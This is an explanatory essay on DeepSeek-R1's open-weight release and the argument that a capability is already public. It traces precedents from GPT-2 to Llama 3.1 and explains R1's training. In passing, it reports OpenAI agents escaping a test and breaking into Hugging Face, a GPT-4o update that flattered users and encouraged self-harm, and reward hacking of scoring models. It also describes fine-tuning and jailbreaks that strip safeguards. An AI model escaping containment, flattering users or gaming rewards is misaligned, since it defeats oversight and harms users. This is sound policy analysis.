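# DeepSeek-R1, the releases that followed it, and the argument that a capability was already public

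## What does it mean to release a model's weights, and what does "already out there" claim?

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which means DeepSeek trained it to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. On a number of benchmarks it performed about as well as o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. OpenAI let people use o1 only through its service, while anyone could download R1 and run it.

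A week later, on the night of Monday 27 January, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive in a post on X that The Hill quoted. He promised much better models from OpenAI and wrote that "we will pull up some releases." Many releases from American and Chinese developers followed within weeks, though some would have come anyway. A fast-follow release is one that a developer makes, brings forward or changes because a rival has just released something comparable.

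Altman's post was about competition, but developers have also cited rivals' releases when discussing risk, arguing that a capability was already public and that publishing it again could do little harm. They may have learned from those releases that the danger was smaller than they had feared, or they may have been excusing a choice they made because of competition. Readers can seldom tell which from the wording, because "it is already out there" can mean at least three things.

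### Weights, and who holds them

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. The developer produces these weights by training the model on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. The NTIA, the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications policy, explained in a 2024 report that the weights determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help.

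The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, places models on a scale by how much access their developers allow. The scale starts with models that nobody outside the company can use, followed by models that people reach through an app, models to which other companies' software can send requests, and models that customers can adapt on the developer's own computers. All of these are closed models, because outsiders depend on a service that the developer can monitor and cut off. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. At the far end, the developer also publishes the training data and code, with no limits on use. Most developers who publish weights don't go that far, so "open-weight" describes their models better than the more common "open source".

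The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, and the open frontier is the set of most capable open-weight models. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the open frontier less than a year behind the frontier. By October, according to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, the top eight models on one leaderboard were all closed, and open models were a few months behind.

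### What a developer gives up by publishing

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and monitor accounts and close those that people misuse. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's computers, outside the model, so a person who downloads the weights can run the model without either.

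Trained refusals come with the weights, but fine-tuning can wear them away because they are themselves a product of training. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Companies use it to make models better at drafting contracts or handling a language that the original training covered poorly. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, noted that users have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In their view, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome.

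Developers can keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing a model's refusals uncovers less. Casper and colleagues consider the research so far encouraging for filtering out whole scientific fields. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out because what attackers need to know is closely tied to what defenders need to know.

Closed models have weaknesses too. People find "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's refusals, and researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some developers of closed models sell. But the developer of a closed model can notice misuse, respond to it, and withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues compared two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous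 version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

Hosting sites can take an open-weight model down, which deters casual users but does not remove the copies that people already hold. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point where anyone could block it. The NTIA pointed out that users of the largest models are more likely to need rented data centers, which makes legal requests somewhat more effective. A developer can also publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it.

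No government could have withdrawn R1 the way the American company Anthropic withdrew two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government ordered it to bar all foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic responded by quickly shutting them off for every customer. Fable came back about two weeks later (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

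### The case for release

Anthropic's customers might draw a different lesson from those two weeks. A business that had built its products on Fable lost access overnight, through no fault of its own, whereas one running downloaded weights would have carried on. Independence from a supplier has become one of the main reasons for choosing open models. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) lists it alongside cost and control of data, and notes that Canada's national AI strategy treats open-source AI as an alternative to relying on a few proprietary systems.

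Privacy is a related benefit. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending its records to the developer. But this also means the developer can't see how people use the model, including when they use it to commit crimes.

With a model's weights, researchers can examine it directly and test changes to it. Casper and colleagues credit R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Most universities could not have afforded to train such a model, since Bengio and colleagues estimate that the leading ones cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. That cost is also an obstacle for poorer countries and for speakers of languages that large developers neglect.

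Releasing weights also increases competition, because many firms can then offer the same model, and prices fall. The European bank Revolut says its coding costs dropped by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from American closed models to Chinese open-weight ones, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. That figure covers one company and one kind of work. Some advocates care less about prices than about power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, whom *Media Monitor* cites, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power.

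Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026) is the industry's fullest statement of the case for open weights. Its signatories, who include Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that outside scrutiny finds flaws a single company would miss. At least one incident supports them. When OpenAI's agents escaped a test that summer and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face defended itself with open models because it could not get access to sufficiently capable closed ones, according to Philip Rathle, a software executive who spoke to Cybernews.

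Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement that accepted much of it, including the points about access, competition and customer control. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but he rejected the assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the reverse in biology, where an attacker might quickly make a pandemic virus with materials that are easy to get, while a defense would take years to put in place. He wanted developers to test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells closed models and many of the signatories sell the chips, computing services and software that people use to run open ones. Whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers is still a factual question, and the answer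 may differ between hacking and biology.

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private, others can reproduce some of its capabilities through distillation, which means training one model to imitate another by using the other's outputs. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, and a rival can attempt it with access only to the original model's answers. After R1 appeared, OpenAI said it was investigating whether DeepSeek had improperly distilled its models. OpenAI's terms of service forbid distillation by anyone building a competitor. Altman was relaxed about the practice, saying "Whatever, that's fine" in remarks that The Hill reported. Amodei has been much less relaxed, and argues that distillation on an industrial scale can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. If he is right, part of what a closed developer withholds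 may soon become public without its consent, which would make it easier to claim that a capability is "already out there".

### Three claims in one phrase

Closed developers use the argument too. When the government ordered the suspension of Fable 5, it was apparently worried about a jailbreak that got the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied in a statement that this level of capability was "widely available from other models", naming one of OpenAI's. It added that nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak that had led to harm. The first claim is about what people could do without Fable and the second is about what had happened since its release, so either could be true while the other was false.

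The *counterfactual claim* is that releasing a model adds little harm, because anyone who wants to misuse it can already use another. This is a claim about marginal risk, the difference in risk between a world with the release and a world without it. The baseline is the models and tools that already exist. The claim can be true even if the capability is dangerous, but only if the existing model is a real substitute. A closed model that its developer monitors is a poor substitute for weights that nobody can monitor. The NTIA used marginal risk as the framework for its own report, but still warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

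The *informational claim* is that a rival released something similar and nothing terrible happened, so the danger is smaller than we thought. This concerns the capability itself, so it would matter even to a developer with no plans to release anything. Its strength depends on whether harm would be visible by now and on how closely the rival's model resembles the one in question. The NTIA was cautious about the resemblance, holding that research on released models offers relatively little support for conclusions about more capable future ones.

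The *competitive claim* is that restraint puts us at a disadvantage and protects nobody. The disadvantage may be to a company or, as in the July letter's warning that premature restrictions could "drive innovation overseas", to a country. It can be real without being evidence about danger. The claim that restraint protects nobody repeats the counterfactual claim and needs the same evidence. Opponents of a restriction can argue that it protects nobody whatever they think of open weights in general. Amodei, who regards open-weight models as potentially riskier than closed ones, opposed a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models partly because, as he wrote for Anthropic, the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses.

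One of the three claims can hold while the others fail, as an invented case shows. Birch, a software company, publishes the weights of a model that can find flaws in the controllers of town water pumps. Its rival Alder has an unreleased model with the same skill and no more. Two months later, criminals use Birch's model to cut off a town's water. The counterfactual claim largely holds, because the criminals have Birch's model whatever Alder does. The informational claim fails, because the attack has shown that the danger is real. The competitive claim also fails, because Alder sells to hospitals that would never buy from Birch and so loses nothing by waiting.

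In a different version of this example, three months pass without an attack, and Alder's customers are leaving for Birch. Alder's unpublished tests show that its model can also break into the controllers of electrical substations, which Birch's cannot do. These tests are a private signal, meaning evidence about a model's danger that only one developer holds. The counterfactual claim now fails, because Alder would be releasing an ability that nobody could download before. The competitive claim is half true, because Alder loses customers by waiting, but waiting does protect people.

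The informational claim has some support this time, though less than Alder might like. Suppose Alder thought there was a 50% chance that a model like Birch's was dangerous, and that a dangerous model would have only a one-in-five chance of leading to a visible attack within three months, while a harmless one would have no chance. Three months without a visible attack should then lower Alder's estimate from 50% to about 44% (0.4 divided by 0.9). Even this small drop applies to water pumps and gives Alder very little information about substations.

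In both versions, Alder could announce its release by saying that comparable models are already available. If Alder had lowered its estimate of the danger because of Birch's release or what followed it, that would be informational learning. If Alder released the model to stop losing customers and then used Birch's release to justify the decision on grounds of risk, that would be competitive rationalization.

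Safety frameworks can make the difference easier to see. A safety framework is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities require which safeguards before release, and a capability threshold is the level above which stronger safeguards are required. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. If a developer learns that a capability is less dangerous than it believed, it has grounds to raise the threshold for everyone, including itself, whatever its rivals do next. If it still believes the capability is dangerous but thinks its own release would not add to the danger, it has grounds only for an exception, which should lapse if the rival's model turns out to be weaker than its own. A developer that mainly fears losing customers has a motive to do either and to present the decision as a judgment about risk.

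## What did the open-weight releases before 2025 set off?

When R1 was released, developers had been arguing for six years about whether a capability was already public. OpenAI faced the question in 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version.

### GPT-2 and the nine-month wait

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the web. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. It could continue a prompt for a page or more in coherent prose, although getting a good sample took a few tries. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), written by a team that included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, explained that people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The team called the decision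 an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today."

OpenAI expected other researchers to reproduce the model and perhaps publish it. It hoped that holding back would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to do.

In May OpenAI published a version with 345 million parameters and shared the larger ones privately with partners who studied AI and security. It said it released the smaller version partly because it judged that many others could already train something as capable. OpenAI applied this counterfactual claim only to that version, and still thought the full model carried a substantially higher risk of misuse.

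Copies can be hard to judge, even for the people who make them. That summer a researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had reproduced the full model and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, later recounted. Leahy had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but after OpenAI helped him evaluate his model, he reported in his *Addendum* that it was much weaker. On one standard test of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 18.67 and his model scored 43.79. He doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest version OpenAI had released. He still decided not to publish it, partly because someone might have used it as a shortcut to a better one.

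By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a model as large as the full version, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had also adopted OpenAI's cautious practice of releasing models in stages. AI21 Labs, a startup, published only the 345-million-parameter version of its text generator and described it as equivalent in size to models that were already public. AI21 treated what others had released as an upper limit on its own release. Developers later used the same comparison mostly to justify releasing more.

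OpenAI published a version with 774 million parameters that August. Later the same month, two master's students at Brown University published a replica of the full model. In *OpenGPT-2* (2019), Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training it took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which Google had donated. The students had no experience with language models, so they reasoned that many others could do the same and that OpenAI's delay was protecting very little. They also argued that large language models were the best available tools for countering machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. On most tests their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's, which made it a real substitute, unlike Leahy's replica, and anyone could download it.

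OpenAI waited until November to publish its own version, though it could have done so the next day and said that it added nothing. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI acknowledged that larger language models had come out since August, but said it had kept to its original schedule to show other developers how a complete staged release worked.

### What OpenAI learned by waiting

OpenAI gave two main pieces of evidence for releasing the full GPT-2 model, and neither came from a rival. One was a survey by Cornell University researchers that asked people how credible they found text from different versions of GPT-2. The version with 355 million parameters (OpenAI's corrected count for the May release) scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first raised the score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI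 said the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. The survey is reasonable evidence of how much the full model added to the version before it, but weaker evidence of whether that earlier version had been safe to publish.

The other was that OpenAI had looked for misuse and seen "no strong evidence" of it. It had found some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions and no actual cases. There are reasons to think it could have missed a lot.

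OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of text from the full GPT-2 model. Suppose that one in every thousand posts on a website is machine-written and that the detector also wrongly flags 5% of human posts. For every thousand posts, it would flag about 50 human ones and, most likely, the machine-written one, so only about one flag in fifty would be correct. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable system would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. A spammer who used GPT-2 quietly in 2019 had a good chance of going unnoticed, so the absence of known cases was weaker evidence than it looked.

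Some other findings suggested more danger. In an earlier study, 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected some of the samples they saw. OpenAI said in August that results like these made it more cautious. By November, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI published these results in the post releasing the full model.

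GPT-2 is still the clearest early case of a developer trying to learn how dangerous its model was before deciding what to release. OpenAI released it in stages, and *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the project, describes the gaps between stages as time to study risks and benefits. OpenAI asked outsiders to study the model and said in August 2019 that their findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plans. OpenAI also had less to gain from releasing quickly than developers would later, because it did not yet sell access to its language models.

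OpenAI learned mainly from its own smaller releases. Its rivals had shown that others could build such a model, which supports the counterfactual claim, but OpenAI did not argue that the Brown students' release had proved harmless. OpenAI finished its releases on the planned schedule, so nobody can tell how bad the evidence would have had to be for it to stop.

### LLaMA escapes

By 2022 Leahy had helped found EleutherAI, which published an open model with 20 billion parameters that February. Meta offered researchers a much larger one, OPT-175B, on request and for noncommercial use. Leahy welcomed the release but told IEEE Spectrum that Meta's terms fell "short of truly open".

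Meta used similar terms for LLaMA, which it announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) presented the model as a way for researchers without much computing power to study problems such as bias and false statements. Meta said it would approve applicants case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse." It was not claiming that the capability was already public, and if it had thought so, it would have had little reason to screen applicants.

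About a week later, someone posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* (2023) called it the first public leak of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Users put copies on Hugging Face and GitHub, and Meta filed takedown requests. According to *Runaway LLaMA* (2023), one user ran the 65-billion-parameter version on a single data-center chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion version on a MacBook Pro. LLaMA had outperformed GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, on all 20 tasks in Meta's tests, so people were now running a model better than GPT-3 on a laptop.

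New models followed within weeks. Researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to make Alpaca, a chatbot that cost little to train and followed instructions about as well as the model it imitated. This was distillation, and it combined Meta's leaked weights with OpenAI's closed service. Stanford soon took its public demonstration of Alpaca offline, but other developers went on fine-tuning LLaMA with the same examples. The leak may not have caused Alpaca, since Stanford was the kind of institution Meta had meant to give access to, but it did cause much of what hobbyists built afterwards, because most of them would never have qualified for access.

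Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that Meta said it would continue its open research despite the leak, while most of its largest competitors kept their models closed.

On 6 June two senators, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their U.S. Senate letter (2023) they accepted that open models help researchers and weaken the hold of a few large firms, but complained that Meta should have foreseen the leak and seemed not to have carried out any meaningful risk assessment. In one example they gave, OpenAI's ChatGPT refused their request for a note pretending to be from someone's son who needed money, but LLaMA wrote it.

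The harms they cited were modest. People had used LaMA to write profiles and hold conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Alpaca had given users false information and troubling answers. They wrote that it was "easy to imagine" criminals adopting the model for fraud and cybercrime. They acknowledged that people had already misused ChatGPT for malware and phishing, which weakens the case that LLaMA added much danger, although OpenAI, unlike Meta, could close the accounts of people who misused its model.

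The senators asked Meta whether it had tracked how people were using LLaMA, including for fraud on its own platforms, and what lessons it had learned. Meta was unusually well placed to answer. The leak had started an unplanned test of what happens when anyone can download a capable language model, and Meta could watch for the results on Facebook and Instagram. Three months without a wave of LLaMA-written scams would have been mildly reassuring if someone was looking for them. When VentureBeat covered the reaction in *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* (2023), Zuckerberg declined to comment beyond reaffirming Meta's commitment to "an open science-based approach". That statement of principle gives no sign that Meta had changed its estimate of the risk.

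### Llama 2 and Mistral

On 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2 in partnership with Microsoft. The largest version had 70 billion parameters. This time Meta licensed the weights to businesses as well as researchers, with conditions on their use.

By then the leak had made one version of the counterfactual claim true. Anyone who wanted a language model for writing spam could already use the original LLaMA, so a release that only matched it would have added little. But Llama 2 was meant to be better, and the leak could not justify releasing the additional capability. When a developer compares each new model only with the last one to become public, every release makes the next easier to defend, even if the total gain in capability since the first model is large. The leak raised the baseline as much as a deliberate release would have, even though it did not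 reflect a judgment that LLaMA was safe.

Meta also had commercial reasons to publish Llama 2. The senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success. Meta would therefore have wanted to publish the model whether or not it had learned anything in the months after the leak, though this doesn't show that its views on risk were insincere.

Mistral released its first language model free to everyone in late September 2023, ten weeks after Llama 2. In December it launched a larger one, Mixtral 8x7B, by posting a torrent link, the same method an anonymous user had used nine months earlier to spread LLaMA against Meta's wishes.

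Two of Mistral's founders, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, co-wrote Meta's original LLaMA paper before Llama 2 came out. They already knew how to build such a model and did not need to see Llama 2 to get the idea of publishing one. Although Mistral's releases came soon after Llama 2, Meta's work probably did more to bring them about than the timing of any single release.

Llama 2 came with a license that restricted its use, and Mixtral was released as a torrent, but the two were about equally available to the people most likely to cause harm. The license gave Meta grounds to act against a company that broke its terms, and large companies have reasons to comply. A criminal who downloaded Llama 2 had no such reason, and the NTIA found that restrictions like these can be hard to enforce.

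### Llama 3.1 and the argument from theft

In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters, about six times as many as the largest Llama 2. Zuckerberg published a letter with it defending open models. He argued, among other things, that keeping weights closed would not stop rival countries from stealing them.

Zuckerberg's counterfactual was unusual because it compared publication with a theft that had not yet happened, while OpenAI had compared GPT-2 with models that others had built or could soon build. Even if he was right about the theft, a government that steals a model has strong reasons to keep it to itself, whereas publishing the weights also gives them to criminal groups that could never have stolen them. His argument is fairly strong against someone who wants to close models only to keep them from China, and much weaker against someone worried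 about fraud or homemade weapons. It also supports better security at least as well as it supports publishing.

The LLaMA leak showed how quickly weights can escape, but it gives Zuckerberg little support. Meta had deliberately shared those weights with a large group of outside researchers, so the leak is little evidence of how well a company can guard a model that never leaves its own computers.

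Meta also made a more measurable argument. In comments to the NTIA that year, it wrote that regulators should compare the risks of open models with those of closed models and older technologies. The NTIA agreed with much of this approach, but it also wanted to know what a new open model would add to the open models already in circulation. That comparison matters most once earlier releases have raised the baseline.

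Meta tested whether Llama 3.1 helped attackers more than web search did. This kind of test is better evidence than a competitor's release of a similar model, because it measures what people can do with the model itself. If attackers with the model do no better than attackers with a search engine, the model probably adds little danger for the tasks tested, whatever anyone else has released. That result would also be evidence about the capability itself, since search engines have been around for decades and their dangers are fairly well known. It would not cover other tasks, or what attackers might manage after months of practice and fine-tuning.

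The size of the model limited who could use it privately. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that running the 405-billion-parameter version would take at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. The chips alone would cost about $200,000. Running the model at its original precision with the longest inputs it could accept would take twelve chips. Most people would therefore have to rent computers or go through a hosting company, which could monitor them. A person could run the original LLaMA at home without anyone knowing, though it was far less capable.

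So the people who could use Llama 3.1 405B without anyone else seeing what they did were mostly those with money, including the governments in Zuckerberg's argument. By early 2025, according to Solaiman and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 were the two highest-scoring open-weight models on a leaderboard run by Stanford University. DeepSeek had trained R1 from DeepSeek-V3.

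## What did DeepSeek-R1 make public?

DeepSeek published R1's weights under the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and sell a model. It also published a paper explaining how it had trained R1, so other developers could try the method on their own models. The release gave outsiders some evidence that a reasoning model could be cheap to make. DeepSeek also offered R1 in a free app, where people could read the reasoning the model wrote before its answer.

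These disclosures matter in different ways to the claim that a capability was already public. Downloading the weights gives a person R1, but not a better model. A developer who learns the recipe can apply it to a stronger starting model and may produce one more capable than R1. Evidence about cost helps rivals guess how many others can afford to do the same. The app reached people who would never download a model, but DeepSeek could filter it or shut it down, as OpenAI could with o1.

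### Training on answers that a computer can check

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model it had trained to predict text. V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, so it takes less computation to run than a model of the same size that uses all its parameters.

DeepSeek first used reinforcement learning to turn V3-Base into an experimental model called R1-Zero. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Earlier work on reasoning had relied heavily on worked examples for models to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek gave R1-Zero none, only questions whose answers a computer could check. For math problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set format, such as inside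 a box, so that a program could compare it with the correct one. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code on test cases. A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned 0, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The model also earned a reward for marking off its reasoning from its answer.

DeepSeek did not score the reasoning itself. It could have trained a second neural network to do so, but during long training runs a model may learn to get high scores from such a network without getting better at the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

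For each question, the model wrote a group of answers, and DeepSeek compared each answer with the rest of its group. The result of the comparison is a number called the advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here rᵢ is the reward for one answer, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all the rewards in the group. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their mean is 0.25 and standard deviation is about 0.433. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer has one of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answer somewhat more likely and those in the wrong answers somewhat less likely.

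If two of the four answers were right, each right answer would have an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −1, so a rare success has more effect than a common one. If all four were right or all four wrong, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the question. The method works best on questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time.

DeepSeek had introduced this method, group relative policy optimization, in 2024. Older methods train an extra model, typically as large as the main one, to estimate how well each attempt should go. DeepSeek used the group's average score instead, which saved much of the computing power. The method also limited how far a single update could move the model and penalized it for drifting too far from a reference copy.

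R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult math competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps. DeepSeek later reported a final score of 77.9%, according to Nature Asia. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to review its own work. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training but became much more common after step 8,000.

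DeepSeek had not told R1-Zero to check itself in this way. But V3-Base was trained on web text up to July 2024, including writing by other AI models, so that text may have contained similar reasoning.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was good at math, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on several thousand examples of long, readable reasoning. Many of these began as R1-Zero's answers. DeepSeek kept the correct ones, had people rewrite some in a more conversational style, and then used a language model to rewrite others the same way.

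DeepSeek then repeated the reinforcement learning with checkable answers, adding a reward for staying in one language. The language reward lowered the model's scores slightly but made its reasoning easier to follow.

DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate a much larger set of examples. The model answered each question several times, and DeepSeek kept only the correct answers, about 600,000. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set.

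R1 then went through a final round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek kept the checkable rewards for math, code and logic. For other requests, it used models trained on human preferences to score how helpful and harmless the answers were. DeepSeek had avoided this kind of scoring model with R1-Zero, and in one experiment the helpfulness scores kept rising even as the model being trained got worse at programming problems.

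DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. This method, called distillation, worked better than repeating R1-Zero's training on a small model. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME when fine-tuned on R1's examples, but the same base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A developer with little computing power would therefore get better results by distilling R1 than by repeating its training. Guo and colleagues encouraged other researchers to distill R1, whereas OpenAI forbids competitors to distill its models.

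The smallest distilled model had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI withheld for nine months in 2019. The distilled model scored 28.9% on the AIME. GPT-4o scored 9.3% but did much better on a test of graduate-level science. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can run on an ordinary laptop. R1 itself is about two-thirds larger than Llama 3.1 405B, which was already too large for most people to run on their own machines.

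### How R1 compared with o1

Guo and colleagues compared R1 with V3, the ordinary chatbot that DeepSeek had made from the same base model, and with the December 2024 version of o1.

| Benchmark | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (math problems) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
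| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek tested R1 itself but took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because OpenAI's service was hard to reach from mainland China. Small differences between the two models' scores therefore mean little. R1's training data may have included some of the test questions, although DeepSeek tried to remove them. The 2025 AIME is a better check because it took place after DeepSeek trained R1. R1 scored 75% on it and o1 scored 80%.

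R1 also did well with ordinary users. Four days after its release, it shared first place with o1 and a Google model in a style-adjusted ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two anonymous models.

R1 improved on V3 most in math and contest programming, where a computer can check the answer. It improved less on practical software work, to which DeepSeek had applied little reinforcement learning. R1 also answered far fewer questions about obscure facts correctly than o1 did. The benchmarks are therefore an uncertain guide to danger, because some harmful projects may depend on working through a hard problem and others on knowing particular facts or having laboratory experience.

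### What the cost figures cover

DeepSeek estimated R1's cost at $294,000 by multiplying the hours it had used on Nvidia's H800 chips by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 hours, creating the fine-tuning examples took 5,000, and R1 took 41,000.

The calculation leaves out salaries and the preliminary experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with different chips. It also leaves out at least two other approaches to reasoning that DeepSeek tried, which did not work well enough to use.

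It also leaves out V3-Base, which cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Even with V3-Base included, the total was well below the tens of millions of dollars that rival models are thought to have cost. But comparing it with the hundreds of millions that Bengio and colleagues estimate for developing a leading model would be misleading, because development includes much more than the final training runs.

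For a rival deciding whether others could follow DeepSeek, R1's $294,000 training cost is in some ways a more useful number than V3's $6 million. V3 was an open-weight model too, so another developer could start from it without spending the $6 million. But DeepSeek did not disclose R1's training cost until September 2025. In January, rivals could read that the method required no extra model and few worked examples, and they could infer that it was fairly cheap, but they did not yet know how much it cost.

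### Could other developers repeat it?

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that outsiders need the data and the code, as well as the weights, to repeat a model's training. DeepSeek did not publish R1's training data with its paper. But R1's training depended mainly on questions with known answers, which other developers could collect themselves. DeepSeek took many of its programming problems from public contest websites.

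DeepSeek also described approaches that had failed. It tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, but the steps were hard to define and to check. It also tried a search method borrowed from programs that play Go, but found that a language model has far too many possible next words to search the same way. DeepSeek cautioned that others might still get these methods to work, but a rival that trusted its account could save months by not trying them first.

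Other laboratories tried to reproduce the training. By September 2025, their results had persuaded Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for the journal Nature, that "you can get very high performance just using pure reinforcement learning." In the Nature news article that quoted him, Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, said that almost all work that year on reinforcement learning for language models might have drawn on R1 in some way.

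The replications are also relevant to OpenAI's suspicion that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek told Nature's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that V3-Base would have picked up AI-written text from the web. Tunstall could not be completely sure this was true, but he thought DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough to work without such copying. If he is right, OpenAI could not have kept this capability to itself just by guarding its service more closely.

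### What people knew about R1's safety

DeepSeek's January paper had no section on safety tests. Guo and colleagues wrote that the last stage of training was partly meant to make R1 harmless, and that they had checked both its reasoning and its final answers for harmful content. The only result they gave was indirect. After this training, R1 refused some questions on a Chinese test of factual knowledge and scored 63.7%, when it could otherwise have scored more than 70%. The paper did not show whether R1 would also refuse dangerous requests.

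By April 2025, results were available from HELM, an independent testing platform at Stanford, which had given R1 four sets of safety questions on subjects such as fraud, self-harm, violence and discrimination. R1 scored between 95% and 98% on each, close to its American rivals o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

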